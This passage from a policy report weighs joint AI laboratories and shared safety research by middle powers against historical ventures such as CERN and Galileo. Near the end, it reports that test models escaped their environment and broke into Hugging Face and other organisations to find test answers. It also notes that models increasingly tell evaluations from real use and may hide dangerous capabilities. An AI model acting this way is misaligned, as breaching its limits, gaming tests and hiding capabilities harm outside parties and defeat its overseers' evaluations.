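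The United States also gained some influence over Galileo's future. If either side wants to change its signals, the other has three months to raise security concerns, and if it does, the two must consult. Europe may not pass on American technology to other countries without written permission, which mattered because China was a partner in Galileo. In return, the United States supplied tightly controlled atomic clocks, according to AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007). Both sides promised not to favour their own manufacturers.

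The United States accepted an independent competitor and agreed to add the shared civilian signal to future GPS satellites. Accounts differ on who gave way over the signal's design. Lewis says the United States in effect accepted the European structure as an international standard. But Carstens (2004), in *EU and US reach agreement over Galileo satellite*, reported that the Commission had preferred another version and conceded to the American choice. Both may be partly right, since the Americans chose the version but would have had much less reason to change GPS without Galileo. The two governments also agreed not to "unduly disrupt or degrade" civilian signals, which made it harder for the United States to return to its pre-2000 policy.

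Galileo comes closest to passing the test of leverage. The United States changed its plans for a system it owned, probably would not have done so otherwise, and could not stop Europe by objecting. But the United States also influenced Galileo, and Europe's influence was expensive. A plan for private companies to share the cost collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the funding. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, eight years late, by which time the project had cost about €10 billion.

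### When pooling gave influence

| Venture | What the members pool | Who decides | Cost and time | Effect on a stronger outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Money for shared accelerators | A council with one vote per state | Nearly 5 years to set up; about $6 billion for the LHC | The US helped pay for the LHC after cancelling its own collider |
| ITER | Mostly components | A council of seven members, each of which buys its own parts | €25.8 billion for Europe alone; experiments put back from 2020 to about 2035 | No clear effect, since the strongest states are members |
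| Airbus | Government loans, factories and engineers | National partners until 2001, then a single company | 33 years to overtake Boeing in deliveries | Boeing changed its plans for the 737 |
| Galileo | Money for satellites | EU governments and the Commission | About €10 billion and 17 years from the start of negotiations to first services | The US accepted a competitor and agreed to a shared civilian signal |

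In the successful cases, the outsider had a practical reason to respond. American physicists wanted to use the LHC because they had no comparable machine at home. Without responding, Boeing would have lost orders to the A320neo, and the US military would have faced interference from Galileo. Pooling alone was not enough to get a response, as ITER's relations with private fusion companies show.

Reliable long-term funding also mattered. CERN's members pay according to a formula, while the American collider in Texas needed a new vote in Congress every year. Galileo shows that a promised project can have an effect before it is built, if the other side believes it will be funded. The EU's AI gigafactories are less convincing because most of the EU's funding for them is still uncertain.

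The case for central decisions is a little weaker. CERN supports it, and so does Galileo, where Washington had to deal with one negotiator for 25 states. ITER shows what can go wrong without central decisions. But most of the American contribution to the LHC was also equipment, with $90 million reserved for purchases from American companies, and it went smoothly. It seems to have gone better than ITER because the Americans supplied a small, well-defined part of a machine for which CERN had overall responsibility. Sharing contracts by nationality is therefore manageable if someone at the centre can make decisions and cover the gaps.

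CERN, ITER, Airbus and Galileo are a biased sample because all four lasted long enough for people to write about them. Other joint ventures with long-term funding and strong central management may have failed without attracting much attention.

### How well the comparison fits AI

CERN is a popular model for AI, but its founders chose research that was easier to share because it had little immediate military or commercial value. They also banned military work and agreed to make all their results available. Frontier models are valuable because competitors do not have them. The US government also treats them as a security matter, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. Chatham House argues in its article on a "CERN for AI" that a new public institute would be unlikely to control the most capable systems. It would have to rely on companies for information and would often learn about problems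 late.

The United States also needed CERN because Congress had cancelled the only American machine that could have rivalled the LHC. American AI companies do not need a European laboratory in the same way, because they already have their own computing clusters.

Speed is another difficulty. CERN's founders took longer to get from the first speech to a treaty in force than the four years that have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chatham House makes the fair point that AI chips are modular, so a joint institution could expand much faster than a physics laboratory can build an accelerator. But Europe's experience with gigafactories suggests that governments may take longer to agree on funding than engineers take to install the chips.

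Airbus and Galileo are better comparisons in some ways, because they dealt with commercial competition and strategic dependence. But an airliner can sell for decades, so Airbus had time to catch up. An AI model may lose its lead within months, and a public competitor that took even five years to match today's models would put little pressure on their developers. If it did catch up, the competition could make those developers hurry, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

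Galileo's signals would also have caused a technical problem for the US military wherever both systems were in use. A European AI model does not interfere with an American one, so Washington and the developers could ignore it. American fears that Europe would require people to use Galileo, which Lewis describes, have a closer equivalent in AI. The 2004 treaty obliges each side to consult the other before introducing such a rule, so Europe's ability to set conditions for its own market was part of its bargaining position, alongside the satellites.

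Europe also needed an agreement only with the US government, which owned GPS and could change its signals. In AI, middle powers would usually need the consent of both the developer and its home government.

The closest equivalent to the LHC would be something that developers want but cannot easily build. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could arrange access to models from several companies and compare their safety. A developer would struggle to make this comparison alone, because its competitors would not hand over their unreleased models. But those competitors might not trust an international institute either. Thorough testing may require a copy of the model, and a leak would expose the company's secrets and a system that had not been fully tested. CERN's members did not face this problem because they built their own machines and had agreed from the start to share the results.

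## Could a joint laboratory reach the frontier?

American developers do not need a European laboratory, but middle powers could try to compete with them by building a joint laboratory, where several states would train advanced models together. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, about 2024), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a plan for a large EU institution. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a commercial venture called the Public AI Company. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published later that year by the University of Oxford's AI governance centre, argues for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources but too few to stay at the frontier alone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of the Blueprint's 29 contributors.

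| | CERN for AI | Blueprint | Airbus for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU states, perhaps with like-minded countries later | Any willing bridge powers, with no fixed list | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK and others |
| Money | €31.5 billion over three years | No budget, but expects a leading computing cluster to cost about $21 billion by 2028 | No overall budget; about $150,000 of computing time for a first product |
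| Computers | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" on one to five campuses | Members' supercomputers and gigafactories, perhaps with rented chips at first | Members' existing public machines |
| Staff | 3,000 | No number; would bring leading researchers home from abroad | 10 for the first product, then members' existing teams |
| Security | Two tiers, stricter for dangerous models | Avoid computers that outsiders own or host | Each country runs its models in local data centres |
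| Who owns the models | Member states and companies, as shareholders | The founders decide | Each national organisation owns its own version |

### Three designs

The CERN for AI proposal has the most complete budget. The superchips, each containing two of Nvidia's B200 AI chips, would cost €13 billion. Buildings and cooling would take another €6.5 billion, the connections between chips €5 billion, staff €4.5 billion, and electricity and other running costs €2.5 billion. The staff budget assumes average pay of €500,000 a year, which is generous for a public laboratory but may not be enough to attract the best researchers. Juijn and colleagues note that companies such as Google DeepMind offer them millions of dollars in shares.

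The plan allows at most five campuses because chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly, and long distances slow that exchange. The researchers would work at a single hub, which could be far from the computers. Data centres need space and clean power, while researchers prefer a large city with good transport.

Juijn and colleagues accept that the EU could not simply take €30 billion from its existing budget. They suggest joint borrowing, as the EU did during the pandemic, or a fund to which the Commission, member states and companies would contribute. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, add that shareholders could receive dividends from commercial models. But the plan leaves open how governments would vote and appoint the leadership, questions that took CERN's founders years to settle.

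Most of the laboratory's research would be open to outsiders. A model that crossed a danger threshold would move to a stricter security tier, with defences meant to stop criminal gangs and, at the upper end, most operations by leading state hackers. Governments that wanted to see restricted work would have to meet demanding security standards themselves.

Juijn and colleagues think American companies are too far ahead in computing power and confidential research for even a laboratory of this size to beat them at their own methods. They would therefore divide its chips among three to ten research programmes that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematically guaranteed limits on their behaviour, or tools for understanding what happens inside a model. If one of these became the basis for the next generation of AI, Europe could take the lead. Otherwise, Europe would have a well-equipped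 research laboratory but probably no frontier model.

The Blueprint is more ambitious and argues that a partnership could produce frontier models within a few years. Its economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it rises with use. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training, and each could pay for its own use of the model.

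Abecassis and colleagues were counting on five European gigafactories by 2027, but the sites may not open until 2028. The Blueprint's evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left home long ago and now work for American companies. A partnership could approach all 87, but the count doesn't show how many would join.

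Tan and colleagues worry more about whether anyone would use the result. In July 2025, ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 per cent even in France. They think that public research consortia, including a CERN for AI, have the wrong incentives for making products people want. The company they propose would sell access to its models under a shared brand. National organisations such as Mistral, Cohere or the Japanese institute RIKEN would collaborate on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Each would then adapt the shared model to its own language and culture. A version of the plan in the Taipei Times (2025) would make the shared models freely available.

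The company would start with two to four laboratories and build its first product from existing open models. Tan and colleagues also rule out permanent national quotas and want a plan for shutting the company down if it fails, both sensible precautions given ITER's history.

### How much computing a frontier model takes

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

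Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a laboratory has 25,000 chips, about as many as JUPITER, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If they run at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ operations

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The company said that many took "considerably less" and that the total includes the later stages of training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 25,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ in 116 days. Europe already has a machine of about that size, so it could match the operations used for most of those models if EuroHPC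 and Germany gave the machine nothing else to do for four months.

The run would also be fairly cheap. Performing 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $100 million at the price of about $1.50 per hour that Tan and colleagues assume for their first product. Even if chips now cost several times as much to rent, a few governments could easily afford it. Tan and colleagues request 100,000 chip-hours for their first product, only about a seven-hundredth of what the run would need, so that product would test cooperation and demand, not attempt to reach the frontier.

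The Blueprint's estimate is much higher. Abecassis and colleagues start with the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, which cost about $480 million. They assume the cost of the largest runs will keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as it did from 2016 to 2024, which would bring it to $6.6 billion in 2028. Anthropic's figures suggest a developer can reach the frontier for much less, although they do not show that a new laboratory could.

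Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a claim about "most" Claude models may not cover them. Anthropic also believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家. A laboratory without Anthropic's methods might need several times as much computing to match Claude, or might be unable to match it.

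### What the final run leaves out

Developers try many ideas on a small scale before the final training run and abandon most of them. Anton Leicht thinks that low figures for the final training runs of Chinese models have misled governments because they leave out this earlier work. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) explains that a competitive laboratory also needs computing power for experiments and for the AI agents that help with its research.

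Reinforcement learning adds another kind of cost. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results. Kaplan describes how developers use it to teach models to write code, solve scientific problems and behave honestly. Anthropic's total already includes the operations for this stage, but someone must first design many suitable tasks and reliable ways to grade them. The Blueprint proposes that countries share the cost of expert labelling, which would help with part of this work.

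Published research does not explain everything a frontier developer does. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, had special access to Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers. A joint laboratory would have to rediscover unpublished methods or hire people who knew them.

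Hiring is the more practical option. Leicht calls it a mostly legal form of industrial espionage, since researchers take what they have learned to their next employer. But he expects it to become less useful as companies share secrets with fewer employees and leave more of the work to AI.

AI assistance could also make the leaders harder to catch. AP (2026), citing METR's assessment, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects progress to accelerate further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. A developer can use its best model internally before anyone else has it, while a new laboratory would have to buy access to a competitor's model. Leicht notes that Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced systems for developing rival ones.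 More efficient training therefore helps newcomers with the final run but may help the leaders more.

Finally, the laboratory has to run its models for users. This takes many more chips, but it brings in revenue, which American developers use to pay for their next models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends binding agreements between governments to buy from one another's suppliers, which would guarantee the laboratory some customers. The agreements would be easier to defend if the laboratory's models were nearly as good as the American ones.

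### Budgets and a moving target

Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The CERN for AI would spend €10.5 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of what the five companies may spend.

That comparison is a little unfair because the companies also buy equipment to serve billions of users and to rent to other businesses. Comparing the laboratory with a single developer is more useful. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent the Colossus cluster, according to Leicht. That contract would cost $15 billion a year, more than the annual budget of the CERN for AI.

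A joint laboratory would also have to catch up with competitors that are still growing. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If that continued, a site designed to match the record at the time its members approved it would have about a sixth of the record capacity when it opened 18 months later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

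A coalition could rent computing power while building its own sites. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so there is a large supply outside the best-known laboratories. But Abecassis and colleagues warn that foreign owners could cut off access or tamper with the work, so renting would be suitable only at the start.

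### Leicht's case for importing AI

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers need frontier AI but should buy it rather than build it. A developer needs money, energy, chips and talent, and eventually enough revenue to pay for the next round of investment. He thinks every country except the United States and China is already too far behind on these. Even the most ambitious middle-power projects aim for the computing capacity that the United States had the year before.

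Leicht also doubts that a new method would let a poorer laboratory avoid competing for chips. Finding one takes many experiments, and the method would probably still work better with more computing power. American companies are also looking for new methods, and have introduced several without losing their lead. This is a serious problem for the CERN for AI, which relies on research that companies neglect. Neglected ideas sometimes turn out to be important, but a government that counted on finding one first would be taking a large risk.

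Leicht also worries that a failing project can look successful for years. A government that has spent several hundred million euros on a national model will be reluctant to admit its mistake. It may even press its civil servants and companies to use an inferior product to keep the developer in business. He would prefer governments to negotiate long-term access with several foreign developers and keep their own secure data centres for sensitive work.

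### What a serious attempt would need

Leicht took the idea of a joint laboratory more seriously after Washington's June 2026 order to Anthropic. If the United States might cut off foreign access again, and if frontier AI becomes essential to a country's economy and defence, he thinks the case for building a frontier model is hard to resist. Leicht estimates that it would cost about $500 billion over four years:

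| Item | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented chips and converted public supercomputers until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Existing AI companies, or the parts worth buying | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | $13 billion |
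| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

He warns that the individual numbers may be well off and hopes only that they are the right order of magnitude. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 3 million chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than a day, so nearly all of this computing power is for experiments, AI agents and later models. That is why his estimate is so much higher than the cost of a single run.

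Leicht's laboratory would have about as many staff as the CERN for AI but spend roughly nine times as much on them each year. It would need about seven founders with packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, and 150 senior researchers on $5–8 million a year. It could not offer shares that might rise sharply in value, so it would have to pay in cash and also compensate recruits for the shares they gave up by leaving American companies.

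The most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts that they can be relied on to join, because they depend on the United States for security. Members would commit most of their funding and facilities in advance and lose their investment if they left. The laboratory would operate like a private company, with a senior political representative from each country to deal with governments. The founding states would own it and could later sell some of their shares, as European governments did with Airbus.

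Leicht thinks a joint laboratory might produce a basic model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of opening its first data centres. The laboratory might match the frontier about two years after its launch. Both estimates assume that the United States would keep selling it chips.

The project would cost $125 billion a year, a little less than the five American companies may each spend on average in 2026. The coalition could borrow that much, but it would need to act with more urgency than the EU has yet shown over its gigafactories. Leicht concludes that governments will not pay for his plan, and he expects some readers to take it as proof that the idea is absurd.

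### What the open-weight gap shows

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership would not need to match American spending. They point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier with less money, through better model designs and a narrower focus. They wrote before *The Moonshot* and do not mention Leicht, but their argument directly challenges his budget.

Recent open-weight models give this argument some support. In December 2026, the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Chinese developers have managed this with much less hardware. In October 2025, China had about a fifth as much AI computing power as the United States, according to the Blueprint.

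However, the other G7 members together had only about a third as much as China. The gap is also larger in some areas that matter for security. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both figures may understate the distance to the real frontier, because developers keep some of their strongest models private. Staying three months behind is also easier than taking the lead, since a follower can learn from the leader's products and train on their outputs.

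A small gap also weakens the case for building another laboratory that trails the frontier. If anyone can download a model three months behind the frontier, a joint laboratory that only matches it gives its members little they don't already have. Abecassis and colleagues reply that such models may not remain available to download. Some licences already restrict military use, and security agencies may block the release of more dangerous models. The leading companies could then pull further ahead.

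Leicht also sees little point in a large public project that aims for second place. He argues that if governments withhold the best models, followers will not be able to study or copy them and will fall behind too. But if the models remain available, importing them is cheaper than building similar ones.

This argument is slightly too simple, because access could be good most of the time and still fail occasionally. The US government lifted its June 2026 order, but another one could last longer. A country with its own model, even one six months behind, could keep public services and companies running until access returned. Leicht accepts this in *Import Imperatives* and suggests that European allies could support a developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback.

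The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Abecassis and colleagues think a partnership would be worthwhile even if it missed the frontier, because it would train researchers, collect useful data and help members use AI in public services. Juijn and colleagues add that a failed laboratory could rent out its chips. Members could get most of these benefits from smaller projects. A joint laboratory with tens of billions of euros could probably train a capable model some months behind the frontier. It would probably need something closer to Leicht's budget, or a breakthrough that nobody can plan for, to reach the frontier and stay there.

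## Would a joint laboratory or a shared research fund make other developers safer?

Governments that funded a joint laboratory could decide how to train its models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still decide how to train their own. Those companies would become safer only if they copied the laboratory's methods, changed their practices to keep customers or staff, or made concessions in negotiations with its member governments.

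The chances of this depend on what sort of laboratory it is. People have used the name "CERN for AI" for three quite different designs:

| Design | What it would do | What it would need from existing frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Competing laboratory | Train its own advanced models | Nothing, though it would compete with them for chips and staff |
| Safety-research laboratory | Study how to make models safe and publish the results | Access to their models for some of the research |
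| Merger | Combine the developers' computers, staff and methods in one project | Their agreement to join |

The Blueprint and Airbus for AI propose competing laboratories, and the Centre for Future Generations' plan combines competition with safety research. According to Chatham House, supporters of a safety-only laboratory want it to supply what companies may neglect, such as tests of a model's robustness and tools for auditing it.

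### Publishing safety methods

A developer is likely to adopt an outsider's safety method if it works on the largest models and doesn't make them much slower, costlier or less capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) met these conditions. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Resolution, a new non-profit that studies alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), calls RLHF today's primary alignment technique. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, helped establish the method at OpenAI and DeepMind. But RLHF also made chatbots more useful, so other developers had a commercial reason to copy it.

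Outsiders have a weaker record. Resolution reports that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train frontier models. Resolution has an interest in presenting existing groups as too small, but several of its founders come from one of those groups, Timaeus, and would have had good reason to mention a success.

A joint laboratory might do more than a shared research fund to make other developers safer because it could test its ideas on its own large computers. It would still need AI companies' help to design good tests, although Chatham House thinks researchers may be able to study a model's internal workings without the latest AI systems.

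### Offering a safer alternative

A joint laboratory could also try to show that a safer model can compete. The model would have to be nearly as capable as the best ones, and buyers would have to be able to tell that it was safer. The second condition is hard to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. A buyer who compares two models' test results may therefore learn little about which is safer.

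Companies have already shown that some safeguards are compatible with a successful product. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. A joint laboratory would have to show something harder, such as that it can hold back a model for months without losing its customers, and none has yet had the chance to try.

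Even a less impressive model could give customers an alternative supplier. This would influence a developer only if customers were willing to switch over safety and the developer valued their business more than the practice they objected to. There is little evidence for this. Competition from Airbus did not make Boeing's aircraft safer, and Mistral, the closest European equivalent to Airbus in AI, had won few chatbot users even in France. An alternative supplier would probably do more to protect its members from losing access than to change how American companies behave.

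### Hiring developers' staff

A joint laboratory could make a frontier developer safer by hiring away valued researchers, if the developer improved its practices to keep them or if their departure slowed dangerous work. Public bodies can attract such people. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says the institute (AISI) has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. There is no sign that either company changed a safety practice in response.

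Hiring researchers away from a developer could even make it less safe, because the developer would lose people who understand the risks and can object from inside. Chatham House reports a related worry that safety researchers in a separate institution would find it harder to monitor companies. Resolution gives two reasons for working outside the companies anyway. Its researchers can speak more freely if they discover that alignment is very difficult, and it thinks company safety teams are pursuing too few approaches, most of them experimental rather than theoretical. Moving therefore makes the most sense for a researcher whose ideas the company would not have pursued.

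Public institutes can lose staff too. Irving was AISI's chief scientist before he and other members of its alignment team founded Resolution with researchers from Timaeus. Its main office is in Berkeley, California. A single American funder is giving it up to $160 million, $52 million of which depends on its hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution pays well above academic rates, though it cannot match the shares that frontier developers offer. A joint laboratory would have to compete for staff with both Resolution and the frontier developers.

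### Gaining a voice in negotiations

Joint research could earn middle powers a place in negotiations if it gave them something the other parties needed. The Astralis Foundation suggests that middle powers could verify agreements as neutral parties, which would require experts trusted by both the United States and China. A joint laboratory could train such experts, but nobody has yet asked middle powers to verify an agreement between the two countries.

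Summits offer some evidence that middle powers can influence companies by bringing them together. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, which South Korea and the UK hosted, companies promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, so the summit did not prompt those, but it may have pushed slower companies to follow. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the other routes, and hosting a summit costs much less than building a laboratory.

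The influence may not last. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the summits have limited long-term effect on policy because they lack a permanent secretariat and each host sets its own agenda. A laboratory with a treaty and a budget would be more durable, but companies would still be free to ignore its members' views.

### Brundage's case for a merger

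Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, would like companies and countries to combine their frontier work in a single civilian project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he gives two practical reasons. The best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one project today, which may not be the one with the most powerful model. A combined project that was far ahead of everyone else could also slow down when it needed more time for safety. He also makes the moral argument that everyone should share in the benefits of very powerful AI because everyone is exposed to its risks.

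His plan has four steps, which would overlap in practice:

1. Build chips and data centres that are secure enough to stop anyone from stealing a model.
2. Do safety research together, let companies look for weaknesses in one another's models, and agree on how much risk to accept.
3. Pool computers, staff and trade secrets to build much more capable models.
4. Share the benefits worldwide, for example by distributing weaker versions of the models.

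Security comes first because a project that pooled everyone's secrets would attract thieves. Brundage would start small, with one company contributing perhaps 1 per cent of its computing power. A second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. Members could also make promises that took effect only when enough others had made them.

Brundage thinks the United States would have to join early and would ideally lead. He also wants early participation from the US's closest intelligence allies, the EU, and countries that matter to the chip supply chain, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The project would have to include China before long. Middle powers would be important members, but they could not start it without the United States.

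Brundage acknowledges several obstacles. The merged project could turn into a large and ineffective bureaucracy. The United States and China barely trust each other, and companies may not think joining is in their interests. Competition law could prevent them from cooperating without special permission. An outside project might overtake the merged one, or a member with a secret project of its own might use its vote to slow everyone else down. He is also unsure what to do about military AI.

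He worries most about concentrating too much power in one place. He proposes keeping the technology together but spreading the decisions among governments, companies and the public, perhaps with some decision-makers chosen by lot. That might work, but the project would have to design those rules before it had a powerful model, because whoever controlled the model could later refuse to share decisions.

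A merger would affect developers more directly than a competing laboratory would, because they would have to follow its common rules. However, no one could impose it on an unwilling company or home government, so it would fail the third question in the test of leverage. Companies have also begun parts of the plan on their own initiative, without a merger. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models in 2025, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits that resemble Brundage's second step.

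### Is a CERN for AI a distraction?

Some people who want a binding AI treaty think a CERN for AI would distract governments from more urgent work. They believe catastrophic risks could arrive within a few years or even months, and that the world mainly lacks enforcement and political will, not research. On this view, a merger combined with a pause in development would help, but the heads of rival companies would never agree to it. Governments might agree to build a competing laboratory, but it would be two or three generations behind. A safety-research laboratory could give excellent advice, but companies would have no obligation to follow it.

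These critics would rather have governments agree on "red lines" that no developer may cross, then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They note that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all called for some form of international oversight. They also argue that political agreement usually comes before technical detail. The EU, for example, passed its AI Act before settling all the technical thresholds or setting up the office that enforces it.

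They are right about practices that need no new science, such as reporting near misses. Companies already know how to do this, but no binding rule in Schwab and colleagues' sample requires it. Similarly, the UN's scientific panel on AI concluded that without independent and standardised testing, the public largely has to rely on developers' goodwill, according to Marks & Clerk's *The United Nations' first scientific report on AI*.

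But enforcement also depends on research. An inspector cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities if a model hides them during tests. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing is getting harder. Inspectors would also need a way to check a company's model without making it easier to steal, which Brundage regards as a major unsolved problem.

The history also supports the critics less clearly than they suggest. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, more than ten years before they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which added to the pressure for the Montreal Protocol two years later. Public research can therefore help create political will. The critics have a strong case against spending tens of billions on a competing laboratory, but a much weaker one against research on testing and verification,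 which is cheaper and would be needed for their treaty.

### Would another competitor speed up the race?

A competing laboratory could make other developers less safe. Brundage thinks the present situation is dangerous partly because several companies have similar capabilities and little time to spare for safety. A strong new competitor would add to that pressure and bid for the same chips and researchers. Any agreement to slow down would also need the consent of one more developer.

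Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who support a multinational partnership, answered part of this objection in *Access is Not Safety*, an essay published by Uppsala University in August 2026. They argue that a country that only buys AI has no say in how developers train and supervise their models or how fast they move. A partnership of democratic states could make these decisions itself. It might put more weight on trustworthiness than a private company does, because its members would want to use the models for sensitive government work.

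Their main evidence comes from July 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Anthropic then checked its records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI had been testing with safeguards lowered, and Anthropic had set up its test environments incorrectly. A more careful developer could have avoided at least some of these incidents.

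This is a good argument for having a say over the models one uses, but it doesn't explain how a partnership would make OpenAI or Anthropic more careful. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also concede that a partnership would not be "safety-leaning by default". They argue for one partly because of the danger of falling behind economically and militarily, and governments that join for that reason will want results quickly. The partnership might then face much the same pressure as a private company.

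The closer a new laboratory came to the leaders, the more it would speed up the race. If it were a year behind, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably pay more attention to each other than to it, but it would win few of their customers. If it were close enough to win customers by being safer, it would also make its competitors hurry. Its founders could reduce this risk by promising not to release any model that failed an independent test, though they would find that promise hardest to keep when they were falling behind.

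### The International AI Safety Report

Countries already share safety research in cheaper ways. The International AI Safety Report, for example, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for the report, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States had supported the first edition but did not nominate a member for the second.

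The countries mainly pool expertise, while Britain provides much of the infrastructure. AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The British government awarded Mila a £720,000 contract for the 2026 edition, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025). The money was for hiring writers, designers and editors, so it excludes AISI's own staff time.

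Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts of the report, but doing so does not oblige them to act on its findings. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. The lack of recommendations also makes the report's influence harder to trace, because there is nothing specific to compare with what companies later did.

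The report could affect developers indirectly, through law. Bengio was also one of the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). He may well have used what he learned from the report, but his involvement in both does not prove it. So far, the report's recorded effects on developers are limited to participation and citation.

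### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists research problems that experts from competing companies and countries agree are worth solving. It describes itself as building on the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the 2025 version, according to Singapore's own account, *Strengthening global AI Safety*. That version covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control systems already in use.

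The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its participants, as well as the Shanghai AI Lab and a Chinese government research academy. These groups seldom work on the same document. Bringing them together, as Singapore did, could help a middle power become a trusted intermediary.

The Consensus's effect on developers is less clear. Astralis says it has already helped to make AI development safer, but the evidence given is that Chinese and American researchers took part, which is the main effect on record. Better evidence would be a company moving staff or computing power to one of the priorities after the conference and citing the Consensus as a reason.

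### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project comes closest to a shared research fund. AISI launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million, including support from Canada's AI safety institute and computing power from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Australia's AI safety institute, Microsoft and OpenAI joined later. The total reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Resolution's grant from one private funder could be worth more than four times as much.

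AISI received more than 800 grant applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects, with grants averaging about £450,000. The grants bring in people from fields such as economics and mathematics who might not otherwise work on AI safety.

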